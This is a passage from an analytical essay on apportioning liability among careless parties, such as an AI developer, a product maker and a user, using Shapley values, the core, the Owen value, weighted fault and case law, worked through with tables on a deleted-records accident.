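Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, start from the less demanding idea that a group should pay at least its potential damage and at most its additional damage. Potential damage is their term for the group's entry in the harm table. Additional damage is the total loss minus what the others would have caused without the group. The core is the set of divisions that respect both limits for every group. If the shares add up to the total, the two limits are equivalent, because one group pays more than its additional damage exactly when everyone else together pays less than their potential damage.

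Courts do use the upper limit. In *Dillon*, a 1932 New Hampshire case that Ferey and Dehez discuss, a boy lost his balance on a bridge and, as he fell, grabbed electric wires that a company had carelessly left exposed, and the shock killed him. The court held that the company owed only the value of the prospects he still had as he fell towards the rocks.

The core in Table 1 is large. D may pay from $0 to $60,000, U may pay from $0 to $30,000, and P pays the rest. The Shapley value is in the middle of each range. But the core also includes the division in which D pays $60,000, U pays $30,000 and P pays nothing, even though P's confirmation step would have saved every file. In Table 3 the core excludes no divisions. The core is useful for ruling out bad divisions, but it is rarely enough to choose a good one.

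The core also fails when harm is overdetermined. Rosaria must pay at least the full loss because Rosaria would have caused it alone, but must also pay nothing because Vincenzo's fire would have caused the same loss anyway. No division meets both requirements, so the core is empty. In the pond example, the core contains only one division, in which the big polluter pays for all the fish and the other two firms pay nothing. The core's upper limit is the but-for test expressed in money, so it has the same problem with unnecessary causes. The Shapley value falls outside the core here and gives a more sensible answer.

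The Shapley value is always in the core when the parties' carelessness compounds, meaning that each party adds at least as much to a large group as to any smaller group inside it. This is true of Tables 1 to 3. It is probably true of many AI accidents too, because safeguards tend to back each other up, so it takes several failures to cause an accident.

### One mistake after another

Ferey and Dehez study cases in which one party causes an initial injury, later parties each make it worse, and none of the later damage would have happened without the earlier mistakes. These cases need far less guesswork than others because the damage added at each stage is enough to fill in the whole harm table.

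Suppose, in a different accident, that D's model corrupts records worth $30,000. P's technicians botch the repair and destroy another $24,000. U then tries to rescue what is left and overwrites $36,000 more. Making each party pay for the damage it did directly looks natural, but U would never have been attempting a rescue without D's and P's mistakes. The Shapley value splits each stage equally among everyone whose carelessness led to it:

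| Stage | Damage ($ thousands) | D | P | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's model corrupts records | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| P botches the repair | 24 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| U overwrites the rest | 36 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 90 | 54 | 24 | 12 |

When harm occurs in stages, the Shapley value charges no party for damage done before it became involved. Ferey and Dehez prove that, for such harm, it is the only efficient rule under which a party's payment doesn't depend on how much damage its predecessors did, and a party that does no direct damage pays the same as the next party in the sequence.

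They compare it with three other rules. The first is an equal split. The second, the "egalitarian non-separable contribution" rule, charges each party everything its care would have saved, then reduces every bill by the same amount to reach the right total. The third, the nucleolus, minimizes the complaint of the group with the most reason to complain, then does the same for the next group, and so on. To see how the rules behave, suppose P's technicians had destroyed $12,000 of records instead of $24,000, with everything else the same.

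| Rule | U pays if P destroyed 24 ($ thousands) | U pays if P destroyed 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 12 | 12 |
| Equal split | 30 | 26 |
| Nucleolus | 18 | 16 |
| Equal reduction from what care would have saved | 4 | 8 |

U did the same thing in both versions, but only the Shapley value assigns U the same amount of blame in both. The last rule is the strangest, because it assigns U more blame when P does less damage.

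Real judgments can have the same structure. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an employee with a leg weakened by polio tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. The hospital then carelessly advised an unnecessary amputation. The bank settled the whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust. The English Court of Appeal valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and left that with the bank. It assigned 25% of the other £112,008, for the amputation, to the bank and 75% to the trust, because the hospital was much more to blame for the amputation. The bank therefore paid about £82,000 in total. It would have paid about £110,000 if the amputation damages had been divided equally, as in the unweighted Shapley value.

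Ferey and Dehez read this as a weighted Shapley value, with the percentages as weights. They argue that the American Law Institute recommends the same two steps, first dividing damages by causation as far as possible and then dividing each remaining part by responsibility. I'm cautious about how much this proves, because for harm in stages every division in the core is a weighted Shapley value for some set of weights, so any court decision that respects the core's limits will fit the theory, whatever percentages the court picks.

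### Rules that break an axiom

Dropping any one of the four axioms allows rules other than the Shapley value, and examining those rules is a good way to judge whether the axiom is worth having.

Without the null player axiom, an equal split is possible. It is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and it gives the right answer in Table 3. But suppose the client's accountant had carelessly chosen a weak password, which nobody ever exploited. If the accountant counts as a fourth careless party, the accountant owes $22,500 under an equal split. Someone has to decide who is in the group before splitting the bill, and that decision requires considering causation again.

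Without symmetry, one could charge each party for the harm it added, taking the parties in the order in which they actually acted. In Table 1, D would pay nothing, P $60,000 and U $30,000. In Table 3, U would pay for everything, which is another case of the "liability sink".

Without additivity, the nucleolus qualifies. In Table 1 it happens to give the same shares as the Shapley value.

The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf developed in the 1960s to measure voting power, does not satisfy efficiency. Like the Shapley value, it averages a party's marginal contributions, but it gives every group of other parties the same weight, whatever its size. In the office case, this amounts to flipping a coin for each of the other two parties to decide whether it is careless. P adds nothing to the empty group, 60 to D, 30 to U and 90 to both, so P's index is 180/4 = 45.

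The next table compares these payments with what each party's care would have saved, scaling the loss of Paul's car to $90,000.

| Rule ($ thousands) | Table 1 (D, P, U) | Table 3 (each) | Paul's car (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30, 45, 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Equal split | 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Banzhaf index | 30, 45, 15 | 22.5 | 45 |
| Saved by that party's care | 60, 90, 30 | 90 | 0 |

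The Banzhaf index agrees with the Shapley value in Table 1, where every part of the loss needed two careless parties. In Table 3, where the loss needed all three, its payments total only $67,500, leaving the client $22,500 short. For Paul's car they total $135,000. One could scale the payments to match the loss, which for the pond gives shares of three fifths, one fifth and one fifth, the same as Braham and van Hees's count. But scaling makes each party's payment depend on the size of everyone else's index, and the rule loses the monotonicity that made the Shapley value attractive.

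### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead measure a party's responsibility by how many other facts would have to change before different conduct by that party would have prevented the harm. If the smallest such number is *k*, the party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). A party that was not a cause gets zero.

If a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, five voters would have to switch before any of the remaining votes became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley value would give each of the winner's voters 1/11 in the first election and 1/6 in the second.

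Degrees of responsibility therefore don't add up to a fixed total. They add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. In Table 1, D, P and U would each have degree 1 for the loss of the full $90,000, since care by any one of them would have prevented a loss of that size. Without a fixed total, the measure is useless for dividing a bill, but it may be closer to how people ordinarily talk about blame. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that the measure captures, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

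The degree of responsibility has some odd results because it counts the changes needed to make an action decisive, regardless of their size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers one voter who controls a single vote and another who controls 1,000 and may split them between the candidates. The small voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because that vote would be decisive if the big voter made one change and split the 1,000 votes evenly.

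Chockler and Halpern build on the account in which only Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. The Shapley value would divide the cost equally between them.

They define a party's degree of blame separately, as its expected degree of responsibility given what it knew or ought to have known before acting. Suppose a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10. Similarly, if U had good reason to think the assistant had only a one in ten chance of deleting anything without asking, U's blame would be about a tenth of U's responsibility.

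### When doing better costs more

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares five methods for blaming agents that act together over many steps. It measures each agent against the best that agent could have done, which is a stricter baseline than reasonable care.

Besides the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, they consider blaming each agent for what it could have saved alone. A fourth method assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than that group could have saved. The fifth, average participation, is their own. For each group, it splits what the group could have saved equally among the members who matter to the outcome, then averages over all groups. "Partly" in the table means the method meets a weaker version of the condition.

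| Condition | Shapley | Banzhaf | Saved alone | Most blame within group limits | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hands out more than the loss | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hands out the whole loss | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| No group pays more than it could have saved | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Equal contributors pay equally | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No contribution, no share | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
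| Share depends only on own marginal contributions and rises with them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Doing better never raises one's share | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |

The condition in the last row, performance monotonicity, says that an agent's blame should not go up if it switches to conduct with an equal or better result while everyone else's conduct stays the same. This condition is new in their paper, and the Shapley value does not satisfy it.

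An example with only D and P shows how the failure arises. Suppose D's model destroys $90,000 of records because P left out the confirmation step. Either a careful model or a confirmation step would have saved everything, so D and P pay $45,000 each. Suppose instead that P had installed a crude clean-up script, which keeps the model away from the records but destroys $80,000 of them itself, whichever model is running. D's flaw then makes no difference, so D pays nothing and P pays $80,000. Given the model D shipped, the script reduces the client's loss by $10,000 but raises P's bill by $35,000.

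Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom together determine both amounts of blame, so any rule that satisfies all three must violate performance monotonicity. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy all four conditions.

How much this matters depends on what P knew, which the harm table does not record. If P had discovered the flaw and installed the script to limit the damage, charging P more for helping is perverse. If P did not know of the flaw, P installed a script that would have destroyed $80,000 of records even with a good model, and the larger bill seems right.

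Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested the methods in simulations. In one, two agents steered the same figure across a grid with hazardous squares, and the second agent could override the first but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent planned its actions using a prediction of the first agent's behavior, whose accuracy the researchers varied. The second agent should receive the least blame when its prediction is accurate. It did under average participation and when each agent was blamed for the loss it could have avoided alone, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

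In the other simulation, four agents all made the wrong choice, and the number who would have had to choose differently to avoid the loss varied from one to four. When one was enough, blaming each agent for the loss it could have avoided alone assigned more blame in total than the loss. When two were needed, the same method assigned no blame, and the Banzhaf index assigned too much. The Shapley values always added up to exactly the loss.

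Average participation fixes part of the incentive problem by leaving some of the loss unassigned. With the entries in Table 1, D would pay about $25,700, P $30,000 and U $21,400, leaving about $12,900 unpaid. A shortfall is tolerable in a blame score for software agents, where the shares don't have to add up to the total, but it makes the method a poor way to compensate a client.

The paper's "Blackstone consistency" condition requires that nobody get more blame just because the evidence about what the agents did is incomplete. It is named after the English jurist who said it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent. Calculating Shapley values from a best guess about each agent's conduct typically broke this condition, and the excess blame grew with the uncertainty. The alternative is to take each agent's lowest plausible share, which never blames anyone too much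 but leaves more of the loss unassigned as the evidence gets worse. In the deleted-records case, the client would then bear more of the loss if logs were missing, even if D or P had failed to keep them.

### Cartels and market shares

European law already seems to call for something like the Shapley value in cartel cases. Firms that form a cartel and overcharge their customers are jointly and severally liable. A 2014 EU directive requires contribution among them to follow "their relative responsibility for the harm caused", but does not explain how to measure it. Napel and Welter propose the Shapley value, with a harm table that lists the overcharge a customer would have paid if only some of the firms had colluded.

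A firm cannot collude alone, so each single-firm coalition is assigned zero damages. Two firms in a two-member cartel therefore always split the damages equally, even if one is ten times the size of the other. The equal split makes some sense because either firm could have restored competition by staying out.

In larger cartels the shares depend on who sold to the customer. Napel and Welter imagine identical cement plants spaced evenly around a lake. A builder on the southern shore would have gained more if a southern plant had refused to collude than if a northern one had, because the southern plants compete hardest for that builder's business. In their basic model, with three otherwise identical firms, the firm that made the sale is responsible for between a third and a half of the overcharge, and each of the others for between a quarter and a third. The seller's share is larger when the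 firms' products are less alike.

The seller doesn't always bear the largest share of responsibility. In one example with three firms, two are close competitors and the third is only loosely connected to them. The close competitors are each responsible for about 35 percent of the overcharge to the third firm's customers, and the third firm for about 30 percent, because most of that price increase came from ending the competition between the other two.

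Lawyers often suggest dividing by market share instead, because the figures are easy to get. Napel and Welter simulated cartels of four firms and compared the Shapley payments with divisions by sales, revenue, profit and number of firms. None of these shortcuts reliably matched the Shapley payments. Dividing by profit was usually among the worst, but it came closest when the firms differed in how strongly they competed with one another. The simulations also assumed that every customer received compensation, which favored the shortcuts because errors on different products can then cancel out.

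These simulations take the Shapley value as the correct answer, so they cannot show that it is fairer than market shares. They do show that market shares are a bad substitute for anyone who wants payments to follow causation. A contract in which D and P divide losses according to what each earns from the assistant has the same flaw, because earnings are very weak evidence of whose carelessness deleted the files.

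The main practical objection, which Napel and Welter quote from an experienced practitioner, is that the necessary figures will be "exceedingly difficult or downright impossible to obtain" in almost all real cases. They reply that rough figures may be good enough. In a companion paper, they sorted partial cartels into two classes by whether they could sustain a significant overcharge, and the resulting shares were surprisingly close to the exact ones.

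The same trick is riskier with only three parties and a lopsided loss. The exact shares were $30,000 for D, $45,000 for P and $15,000 for U. If every row of Table 1 with any loss counts as a total loss, D pays $15,000, P $60,000 and U $15,000. If only rows with losses above $50,000 count, D and P pay $45,000 each and U pays nothing.

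## Many contributors: adding, splitting and leaving out parties

Every calculation so far assumes that the careless parties are D, P and U. That list is a choice, and a different list can give different shares for the same accident.

### One developer or two

Suppose D is two firms. One trained the base model, and the other fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples of office work. The base-model maker never taught the model to ask before overwriting files, and the fine-tuner never tested whether it would ask. If either firm had taken care, the recent records would have been saved.

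Losing those records now required carelessness by three parties instead of two, so the base-model maker, the fine-tuner and P pay $20,000 each. P and U still split the $30,000 for the old records, so P pays $35,000 in total and U pays $15,000. The two developers together pay $40,000, which is $10,000 more than D paid alone, and P pays $10,000 less than before.

Splitting can also reduce the developers' combined share. If either firm's flaw alone would have made the model overwrite files, then neither flaw was necessary for the harm, but P's missing confirmation step still was, so the developers together pay only $20,000.

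| How the developers' flaws combine | Base-model maker ($ thousands) | Fine-tuner | P | U | Developers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flaws necessary | 20 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 40 |
| Each flaw destroys a different half of the recent records | 15 | 15 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Either flaw enough | 10 | 10 | 55 | 15 | 20 |

So a company could change its bill by moving its fine-tuning team into a subsidiary, which is a bad property for a liability rule.

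### Dividing among groups first

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, removes this effect. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes its two steps. The first treats each group as one party and calculates the Shapley value. The second divides each group's share among its members, again by the Shapley method. If the two developers form a group, the first step gives the group $30,000, P $45,000 and U $15,000, as in the original case. The second step gives each developer $15,000. This holds for every row of the table above.

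Averaging over only the orders in which members of a group are next to each other gives the same result. Four parties have 24 possible orders, and the two developers are adjacent in 12 of them. When both flaws are necessary, the base-model maker adds $60,000 in the three of those 12 orders where P and the fine-tuner come before it, so it pays $60,000 × 3/12 = $15,000.

In general, for a party *i* in group *B* with *b* members, where *M* is the set of all *m* groups, the share is

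$$\psi_i(v)=\sum_{R\subseteq M\setminus\{B\}}\;\sum_{S\subseteq B\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(b-|S|-1)!}{b!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup S)\bigr]$$

*R* ranges over the sets of groups other than *i*'s own, *Q<sub>R</sub>* is the set of everyone in the groups in *R*, and *S* is any subset of the other members of *i*'s group. The first fraction comes from the order of the groups and the second from the order within *i*'s own group.

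The Owen value still satisfies a kind of symmetry, which *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) divides into symmetry between groups and symmetry within them. But it gives up symmetry between individuals in different groups, and P can reasonably complain about this. When both flaws are necessary, P and the base-model maker add the same amount to the loss of the recent records, yet P pays $30,000 for them while the base-model maker, only because it belongs to a group, pays $15,000.

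### Who decides what counts as one group

In American courts, a judge or jury usually decides this, working from a short phrase in a statute. They usually start by counting the liable parties. Under the *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*, as Open Casebook explains, three liable defendants bear a third each. Splitting D in two would therefore raise the developers' combined bill from $30,000 to $45,000.

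The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2*, on the shares of wrongdoers, allows a group to count as a single share "if equity requires". The narrower Section 876 of the California Code of Civil Procedure gives a single share to people who are liable only for the wrong of one of them or of someone else, such as an employer and the employee who caused the harm. The two developers would probably not qualify, because each was itself careless. An Alaska statute, which the Alaska Supreme Court quotes in *Universal Motors, Inc. v. Neary* (1999), permits grouping when nobody can tell the parties' separate acts apart. Under that test, how much the developers owe would depend on whether anyone had kept a copy of the base model from before the fine-tuning.

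Iowa law lets a court treat two or more persons as one party. In *Thomas v. Solberg* (1989), an Iowa Supreme Court case about a three-car collision, a driver and the owner of the driver's car apparently counted as one party with 49 percent of the fault, and another driver had 51 percent.

Grouping can also affect how much the victim collects. The Iowa Code's *Joint and several liability* (2015) exempts defendants with less than half of the fault from joint liability. Suppose a jury's percentages matched the Shapley shares. If D counted as one firm, P would bear exactly 50 percent of the fault, and the client could collect the whole $90,000 from P. If D counted as two firms, P would bear 39 percent and owe $35,000.

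Commercial practice is a better guide than abstract equity to whether the two developers should be grouped. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) gives the example of an aircraft engine that fails. The airline can hold the aircraft manufacturer liable without finding out who supplied the engine, and the manufacturer can then pursue the supplier. By analogy, the two developers should count as one party if P bought a finished model from the fine-tuner and never dealt with the base-model maker. If P chose a base model and hired somebody else to fine-tune it, there is much less reason to group them.

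### Leaving a party out

A party that nobody names still affected the accident. If the remaining parties have to cover the whole loss, the court treats the unnamed party's carelessness as part of the circumstances in which it judges them. The next table shows the result for the original three parties.

| Party left out | D pays ($ thousands) | P pays | U pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 45 | 15 |
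| D | – | 75 | 15 |
| P | 60 | – | 30 |
| U | 30 | 60 | – |

If D is left out, its share of the blame falls entirely on P, because D's flaw did damage only in combination with P's missing confirmation step. Leaving out P instead doubles the shares of both other parties.

The AI vendor was left out of an April 2026 case in which a US federal appeals court removed a lawyer and denied the lawyer's fee. The lawyer had admitted that CoCounsel, a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters, made up quotations and misrepresented court decisions. In *When the Tool Breaks*, Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) object that nobody named Thomson Reuters in any proceeding, although it had advertised the tool as reliable. Its absence is not surprising, because the court was dealing with a lawyer's duties to the court and the client. Leaving the vendor out would be much harder to defend in a suit over the client's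 losses.

Investigators can cause the same problem before a case reaches court, for instance by leaving infrastructure off their list of possible causes. Defendants, by contrast, have an incentive to add parties. If D can show that an outside tester carelessly missed the flaw, and that a proper test would have stopped the release, D's share falls from $30,000 to $20,000. Naming the model itself as a party would change the shares again.

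### When everyone's share is tiny

If *n* parties all had to be careless for the harm to occur, each bears 1/*n* of the loss. Ten parties would each pay $9,000 of the client's $90,000 loss, and ninety would each pay $1,000, even though any one of them could have prevented the whole loss by being careful.

Splitting liability among more parties can weaken each party's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose an accident is certain to cause $90,000 in damage unless somebody spends $10,000 on a precaution. If three parties split the liability equally, each would owe $30,000, so somebody has good reason to buy the precaution. If ten parties split it, each would owe $9,000 and would rather pay that than spend $10,000 on the precaution.

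Proportional shares can also make suing pointless. If each defendant owes only its own $9,000 and suing each one costs the client $10,000, the client will not sue anybody. Custers and colleagues favor proportional shares but accept that court procedure would have to change so that the cost of suing ten parties does not prevent justice. Grouping defendants helps only if somebody is liable for the whole group's share, because a $30,000 claim against "the suppliers" is not worth much if the client still has to collect from each supplier separately.

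Blame isn't diluted in this way, because shares of blame need not add up to a fixed total. *Being implicated* describes a man trapped under a beam after an earthquake. Three passersby hear him calling, and each walks on. Any two of them could have saved him, but one alone could not. The harm table is the same as for Paul's car, so the Shapley value would assign each passerby a third. Yet each of them seems to deserve indignation over the man's death, even though no single passerby's failure explains it.

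### When nobody was at fault

In a responsibility void, nobody behaved badly, whereas the passersby all did. *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Shaik, 2026) describes an injured worker whose claim took 14 months to resolve because everyone involved could point to a standard they had met. The vision model was as accurate as the contract required, the integrator had followed the vendor's configuration guide, the plant operator had used the safety protocols the integrator recommended, and the component was within tolerance.

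The gap in responsibility may be smaller than it looks, since a party can meet its contract without taking reasonable care, and whoever wrote the configuration guide may have been careless. But if everyone was careful, no carelessness contributed to the loss, so the worker gets nothing under the harm table and needs a rule that makes somebody pay without being at fault.

In *Collective Responsibility*, the philosopher David Cooper argued that a group can be to blame even if none of its members is, just as a stew can be delicious even if none of its ingredients is. In his example, a tennis club closes for lack of team spirit, although its members paid their subscriptions, came to the socials and tried to be friendly. One can blame the club, which did worse than most clubs would have in its circumstances, without blaming any member.

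David Cooper accepted the controversial conclusion that a party can be responsible for something it could not have avoided. He would blame a driver who lacked the skill to avoid a crash, if most drivers could have avoided it. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, reject this. On their account, a person is responsible only if they could act intentionally, causally contributed to the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. They also assign responsibility only to individuals. So if two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and then guess differently, they are not responsible for missing each other, because neither had a better option.

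Their disagreement matters most inside a single firm. D's engineers might each do what their job required while D as a whole falls short of what other developers achieve. Then David Cooper's view seems right, and D has money to pay with. His view is much less convincing for D, P and U together. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people has no responsibility beyond that of its members, because no further entity exists to bear it. A supply chain is not quite a random collection, but it has no common budget and no one who can answer for it.

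Whether a void exists can also depend on what options people had. Suppose D's rules allow a release only if a committee of three finds the model accurate, secure and well documented, with a majority vote on each point. Each member objects to a different point, so every point passes by two votes to one and the model ships, although all three members think it should not. The philosopher Philip Pettit held that nobody is responsible in a case like this. As Duijf and Van De Putte report, Braham and van Hees replied that there is no void if members may vote untruthfully. One dishonest "no" would have stopped D's release. But it is strange to blame a member for voting honestly, and adding a final vote on the release itself would be a better remedy.

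*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) shows that responsibility also depends on timing. Three factories each choose a lake to dump a pollutant in. If they choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that the fish survive in all three lakes, so by the paper's definition none is responsible when fish die. If they choose in turn, the last factory may still be able to save the fish, and is then responsible if it doesn't. Who is responsible changes again if the harm is defined as the death of the fish in Lake B, because the first factory could have used Lake A.

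A process can be designed to have no voids. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when everyone can see all earlier moves, the only processes without voids are "elected dictatorships", roughly those in which earlier moves leave one party able to settle the outcome alone. A confirmation step gives the person who clicks "approve" something close to that power. Somebody is then always responsible, but that person may be an office worker who approves two hundred deletions a day and cannot check them.

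Braham and van Hees prove that if no one person can force every outcome, a process can rule out voids only by allowing people to be responsible for different features of the outcome. No party controlled the whole accident in the office case, so the fragmented responsibility there looks much less like a defect.

### Mapping the supply chain

Courts already have rules for products made from other firms' parts. Under the American component-supplier doctrine, a supplier is generally liable if its component was defective, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and that integration made the product defective. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), in the *Journal of Tort Law*, applies the doctrine to three stages of an AI system's life: programming, fine-tuning and implementation, and counts pre-labeled training data as a component.

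The article lists five factors: which party had the relevant expertise, at what stage a safety measure would have been most efficient, how the system was deployed, whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use, and how far each party took part in the outcome. In the office case, the base-model maker would face liability if its model already overwrote files when it was supplied. If the behavior came from the fine-tuning, the maker would probably be liable only if it had helped with that work. Unlike a brake pad, a general-purpose model mostly lacks a specification, so it is often unclear what would make it defective.

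Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose mapping the whole chain of influence on an Operational Agency Graph. The points are people, organizations and AI agents, and the arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label, such as "control prompt", and a weight of heavy, moderate or light. The weight depends on whether the act gave the AI a harmful goal, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether the act fell short of proper care. AI agents appear on the graph but carry no liability, which passes back to the people whose choices shaped the agents.

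In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an AI agent for a market report, and the agent launches a second agent that copies protected material. The developer had rewarded speed over legal compliance and ignored warnings in the system's own logs, so its arrow in the graph is heavy. The user's arrow is light if the request was innocent and heavy if the user told the agent to get around access restrictions. The graph helps avoid leaving out a party, especially when agents launch other agents. It does not set each party's share of the damages, because two heavy arrows could mean an equal split or 80% and 20%. The weights also combine causation with fault, so a court that used them to adjust Shapley shares might count the same causal contribution twice.

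Custers and colleagues distinguish four kinds of unsatisfactory outcome that gaps between parties can produce: nobody is liable, the wrong party is liable, several parties are liable but escape by blaming one another, or several legal systems compete and each party relies on the one that suits it. They attribute these gaps to treating design, deployment and use as separate stages, when in practice developers keep updating a system and users help to train it. They propose overlapping duties instead, with everyone involved liable unless they could prove that they had no control, and each party paying in proportion to its control.

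Their most useful idea for the office case is a duty to report a problem even if one cannot fix it. If the fine-tuner noticed the overwriting but could not retrain the base model, it could meet its duty by telling P.

The presumption of liability would help a client who cannot see what happened within the supply chain. But overlapping duties add more responsible parties, and if each new party's care would also have prevented the harm, every party's share shrinks. EU policy has also moved away from this approach. The paper cited a proposed EU directive on AI liability as a step in its direction, but the European Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, as Mozilla (2025) notes.

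### Contributors who cannot see the later use

A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, lets anyone download and change the model. The developer usually cannot see who is using it or recall a faulty copy. Any carelessness by the developer must therefore be mainly in what it did up to the release, such as skipping tests or leaving a known danger out of the documentation.

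Publishing the weights does not by itself change the harm table. If D gave away the same flawed model without a warning, and P built the same assistant on it, D's share would still be $30,000. If D had released a model that required confirmation before overwriting, and P had trained that behavior out of it, D's share would be zero. An intermediate case is one where D released the model with a safeguard it knew anyone could remove in an afternoon. Whether D should have released the model at all is then a question about D's baseline.

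Some people argue that free releases deserve an exemption from liability. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) traces this argument to the discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. Traditionally, giving something away did not reduce the donor's liability, and legislatures later added only limited protection. The analogy supports a duty of care, though a food bank can predict how people will use its food much better than a developer can predict how people will use donated code.

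Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openness is a matter of degree and differs from one component to another. If the base-model maker published the weights but kept the training data secret, the fine-tuner could test the model's behavior but could not search the data for the cause of the flaw, so it would be unfair to blame the fine-tuner for not finding it there.

Data suppliers know even less about the final use. Suppose a labeling firm sold D ten thousand examples of tidy-up work in which it had carelessly marked files as safe to overwrite, and D did not check them. If either better labels or a check would have prevented the flaw, the labeling firm, D and P would pay $20,000 each for the recent records. If D had ordered exactly those labels, the firm would normally owe nothing. If the examples had instead come from ten thousand strangers' web pages, all equally to blame, the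 same $20,000 would come to $2 a page, too little to be worth collecting. The strangers also owed the client no duty of care.

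## Weighing fault, and what the division does to incentives

In Table 1, D and P split the $60,000 for the recent records equally, although D knew that its model overwrote files without asking. Suppose P did not know this, and left out the confirmation step because its designers thought customers would find it annoying. Most people would then blame D more than P, even though the loss depended equally on both.

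### Causation first, then responsibility

Under the American Law Institute's volume on apportionment, a court divides the damage by cause before it assigns responsibility. If the evidence gives a reasonable basis for saying that a party caused only part of the damage, the court separates that part from the rest, and it continues until no part can be divided further by cause. It then assigns percentages of responsibility for each part among the parties who caused it.

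The volume names two kinds of factor for setting the percentages but gives no formula for combining them. One is the nature of the conduct, including whether the party was aware of the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm. Causation therefore comes up in both steps, and a court could easily reduce a party's share twice for the same small contribution.

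Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, read the rule as requiring the victim to prove that the defendant's negligence caused some of the damage, and the defendant to then supply the evidence for dividing it. Without that evidence, the law treats the defendant as having caused all of it. To have the damage divided, D would need records showing that the old files were lost because of U's wording.

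Suppose D has them. The first step gives two parts, $60,000 for D and P to share and $30,000 for P and U to share. If the court finds D twice as blameworthy as P, and P and U equally blameworthy, D pays $40,000 of the first part and P pays $20,000. P and U each pay $15,000 of the second. In total, D pays $40,000, P pays $35,000 and U pays $15,000.

These are also the weighted Shapley values for weights of 2, 1 and 1, as Ferey and Dehez's reading of the two steps implies. The weighted version splits each piece of the harm table in proportion to the parties' weights instead of equally:

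$$\phi_i^w(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\in S}w_j}\,\Delta_v(S)$$

Here $\Delta_v(S)$ is the piece belonging to group *S*, and $w_i$ is party *i*'s weight.

The first step matters even when everyone agrees about fault. A jury that skipped it and split the whole $90,000 in the ratio 2:1:1 would charge D $45,000 and charge P and U $22,500 each. U would then be paying for recent records that U's wording did not affect.

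| Weights (D, P, U) | Possible reason | D pays ($ thousands) | P pays | U pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | All equally at fault | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 1 | D knew of the flaw | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| 4, 1, 1 | D knew of the flaw and hid it | 48 | 27 | 15 |
| 2, 2, 1 | D and P both knew | 30 | 50 | 10 |

Whether hiding a flaw makes D's fault twice or four times as heavy as P's is a moral judgment that cannot be settled by mathematics, and the choice changes D's share by $8,000. With extreme enough weights, D's share in Table 1 could be almost anything between zero and $60,000.

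Dehez and Ferey point out that one can also infer the weights from a judgment to which no group can object. If a court ordered D to pay $45,000, P $30,000 and U $15,000, it must have treated D as three times as blameworthy as P. This seems to me the best use of the weighted value, because D's lawyers can then ask why the number was three and whether the court used three in its last similar case.

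The formula goes wrong if one applies it carelessly to overdetermined harm. Suppose Rosaria's campfire was reckless and Vincenzo's was a small lapse, so their weights are 2 and 1. Rosaria then gets two thirds of the negative piece that corrects for counting the lodge twice. As a result, Rosaria pays for one third of the lodge and Vincenzo pays for two thirds, even though Rosaria was more reckless.

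Applying the weights to each group's additional damage, meaning the loss its care would have prevented, avoids this. Neither camper alone could have saved the lodge, but both together could have, so there is one positive amount to divide, and Rosaria pays two thirds of it. Both methods give the same answer when the weights are equal, so the problem appears only when fault makes them unequal.

### What a party believed, and what it should have known

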